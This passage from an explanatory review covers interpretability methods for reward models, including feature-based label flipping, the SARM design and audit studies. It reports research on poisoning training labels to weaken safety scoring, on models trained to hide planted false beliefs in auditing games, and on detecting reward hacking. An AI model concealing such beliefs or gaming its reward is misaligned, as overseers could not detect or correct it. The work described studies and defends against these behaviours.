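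They then used these 32 features to find the training comparisons in which the preferred response looked most clearly safer, flipped the labels of those comparisons, and trained new reward models. For comparison, they also tried flipping labels chosen at random or by the difference in reward between the two responses. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench with 5% of the labels flipped.

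| Labels flipped | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by difference in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The features identified comparisons that mattered for safety but had little effect on chat. Flipping just 0.5% of the labels, about 500 comparisons, reduced the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. Using the features to remove the 4% of comparisons with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy to 94.2% for the smaller model and 96.5% for the larger one, compared with 93.0% and 94.3% after random removal.

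These experiments changed the training data, so they don't directly show that the original reward models used the 32 features to calculate their scores. A classifier that read only the text might have found the same comparisons, and the main experiments did not include such a classifier.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this uncertainty by building the features into the reward model. Its design, SARM, replaces the second half of a language model with an autoencoder's encoder. The reward is the sum of each feature's strength times a learned weight. The decomposition is exact because no other term contributes to the reward and no later layer transforms the features.

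In one experiment, researchers chose the feature most closely associated with preferred responses in safety data and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, the scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. A response without the feature necessarily keeps its score, so the experiment mainly tested whether the feature was specific to safe responses. It didn't test whether training on the new scores would produce a better policy.

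The transparent design did not reduce accuracy. A version with 4.3 billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with 7.5 billion. The score was 68.4 when a randomly initialized layer replaced the trained encoder. Developers who can train a reward model from scratch may therefore be able to get a readable sum without losing accuracy, though how readable it is depends on how readable its features are.

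### Features that detect a finished answer

Features can separate good responses from bad ones without representing quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on the activations Llama-3.1-8B produced when processing 2,000 pieces of reasoning, half of which had received high reward during GRPO training and half low reward. Llama-3.1-8B was an ordinary language model here, not a reward model, and they used the reward only to sort the texts.

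Taken together, the 16,384 features barely separated good reasoning from bad. Their silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap, was 0.005. A selected subset of the features scored 0.79, but the researchers had selected them because they separated the groups.

The researchers then checked what else differed between the groups. Of the high-reward texts, 99% contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward texts. The high-reward texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. Given one text from each group, a classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had ended identified the high-reward text about 70% of the time. A classifier based on words and phrases did so about 84% of the time.

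Much of the apparent difference in reasoning was therefore due to whether the solution was complete. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all, which suggests the selected features had fitted this dataset. Nagilla and colleagues recommend comparing such features with simple text classifiers before calling them reasoning features. The same check would be useful for SAFER's safety features.

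### Audits with a known answer

A strong test of an inspection method is whether it helps investigators find a hidden flaw that researchers trained into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this approach, called an auditing game, as a prominent way to evaluate interpretability tools.

In one well-known game, the organisers taught a language model the false belief that reward models have 52 biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to conceal this belief. The investigators examined the language model rather than a reward model, and the biases were fictional, so finding them doesn't show that a method could find a real bias in a real reward model. The game was still hard, and some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

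In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tried a simple method on a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of this model. They ran the altered model and the original on ordinary web text and listed the tokens whose scores the extra training had raised most often. The list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and several chemical elements, and pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. Using different text exposed other biases. For example, with Spanish or multilingual text, the list included words for colours, which matched a belief that reward models favour colour words in Spanish responses.

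The method uses only the models' output scores, not their activations. Its clues are also easier to interpret for someone who already has the list of biases. For example, the clue "Kotlin" suggests a belief about that programming language, but an investigator would need further tests to find out that the belief is about reward models penalizing one particular feature of it.

*AuditBench* (2026) runs auditing games on a larger scale, with 56 language models and 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Tools that only query the model did best overall, although tools that use its internals helped with some models. The AI agents acting as investigators sometimes failed to use relevant evidence from their tools. The results also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour, so a tool that works on planted flaws may not work on ones that arise in ordinary training.

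Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, came closer to auditing a reward function, but theirs was reconstructed from a policy's behaviour. They trained a scorer to pick out a trained policy's response from several by the starting policy, and its scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original reward. They then used an autoencoder to divide the reconstructed reward into features. To find harmful features, they compared each one's average contribution on known examples of reward hacking with its usual contribution, using a threshold of two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that usually contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would be flagged if it averaged 0.9 on the hacked examples, because that is three standard deviations above normal.

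More than 90% of the outputs that the method flagged as hacked really were. But the researchers tested it on three known kinds of reward hacking and had to supply examples of each first. The method can explain a problem that a developer has already seen and find more cases of it, which is much easier than discovering a new problem.

None of these experiments tests whether investigators can find a deliberately hidden flaw in a reward model from that model's own activations. Nadaf proposes a similar experiment but has not yet run it. Nadaf would train a reward model without data on one aspect of quality, use the library to predict which aspect a policy will exploit, then train a policy to check the prediction. SAFER's altered reward models would also suit such a test, because their creators know which labels they flipped.

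### Who names the features

Inspecting a reward model's internals gives developers evidence that doesn't depend on a second opinion about the response. In the tutor example, the hurried labellers and the reward model trained on their choices agree on the answer 1/6. An inspector might find that most of that answer's score came from confident phrasing, and confirm this by removing the feature. The finding would hold whether or not the labellers and the model agreed.

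This independence is weaker for the names of the features. SAFER and SARM both rely on GPT-4o to describe what activates a feature, and GPT-4o may share mistakes with the reward model. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with people's for 500 random features, and more than 80% were identical. But those ratings were of a feature's relevance to safety, which is easier to judge than exactly what the feature represents.

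Some of the published feature names look doubtful. GPT-4o gave the name "ethical considerations" to a SARM feature that raises the reward, but one of the three passages shown for it is a stock offer to answer further questions. If that passage is typical, the reward model is partly rewarding polite endings, which most developers would view differently from ethics. SAFER's top-ranked feature is labeled as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, yet it is more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones. It may respond to safe answers that discuss such material when refusing a request, but readers would infer the opposite from its name.

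Names that researchers choose for directions in advance can also mislead. Nadaf calculated directions for several concepts from contrasting examples and added them to Skywork's activations. Adding the "confidence" direction raised the reward, but so did adding "hedging", which should be its opposite. Both directions may have captured something else that their examples had in common.

Even when a feature has been named accurately, someone still has to decide whether it should affect the score. Inspection might reveal a preference that controlled changes to the text can't isolate, such as the tutor's preference for full solutions over hints. Suppose the company finds a feature that is active when a response withholds the answer, and that this feature lowers the reward. This is a serious flaw if the company wants its product to teach, but a company selling an answer service could find the same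 feature with the same weight and conclude that its reward model was working properly.
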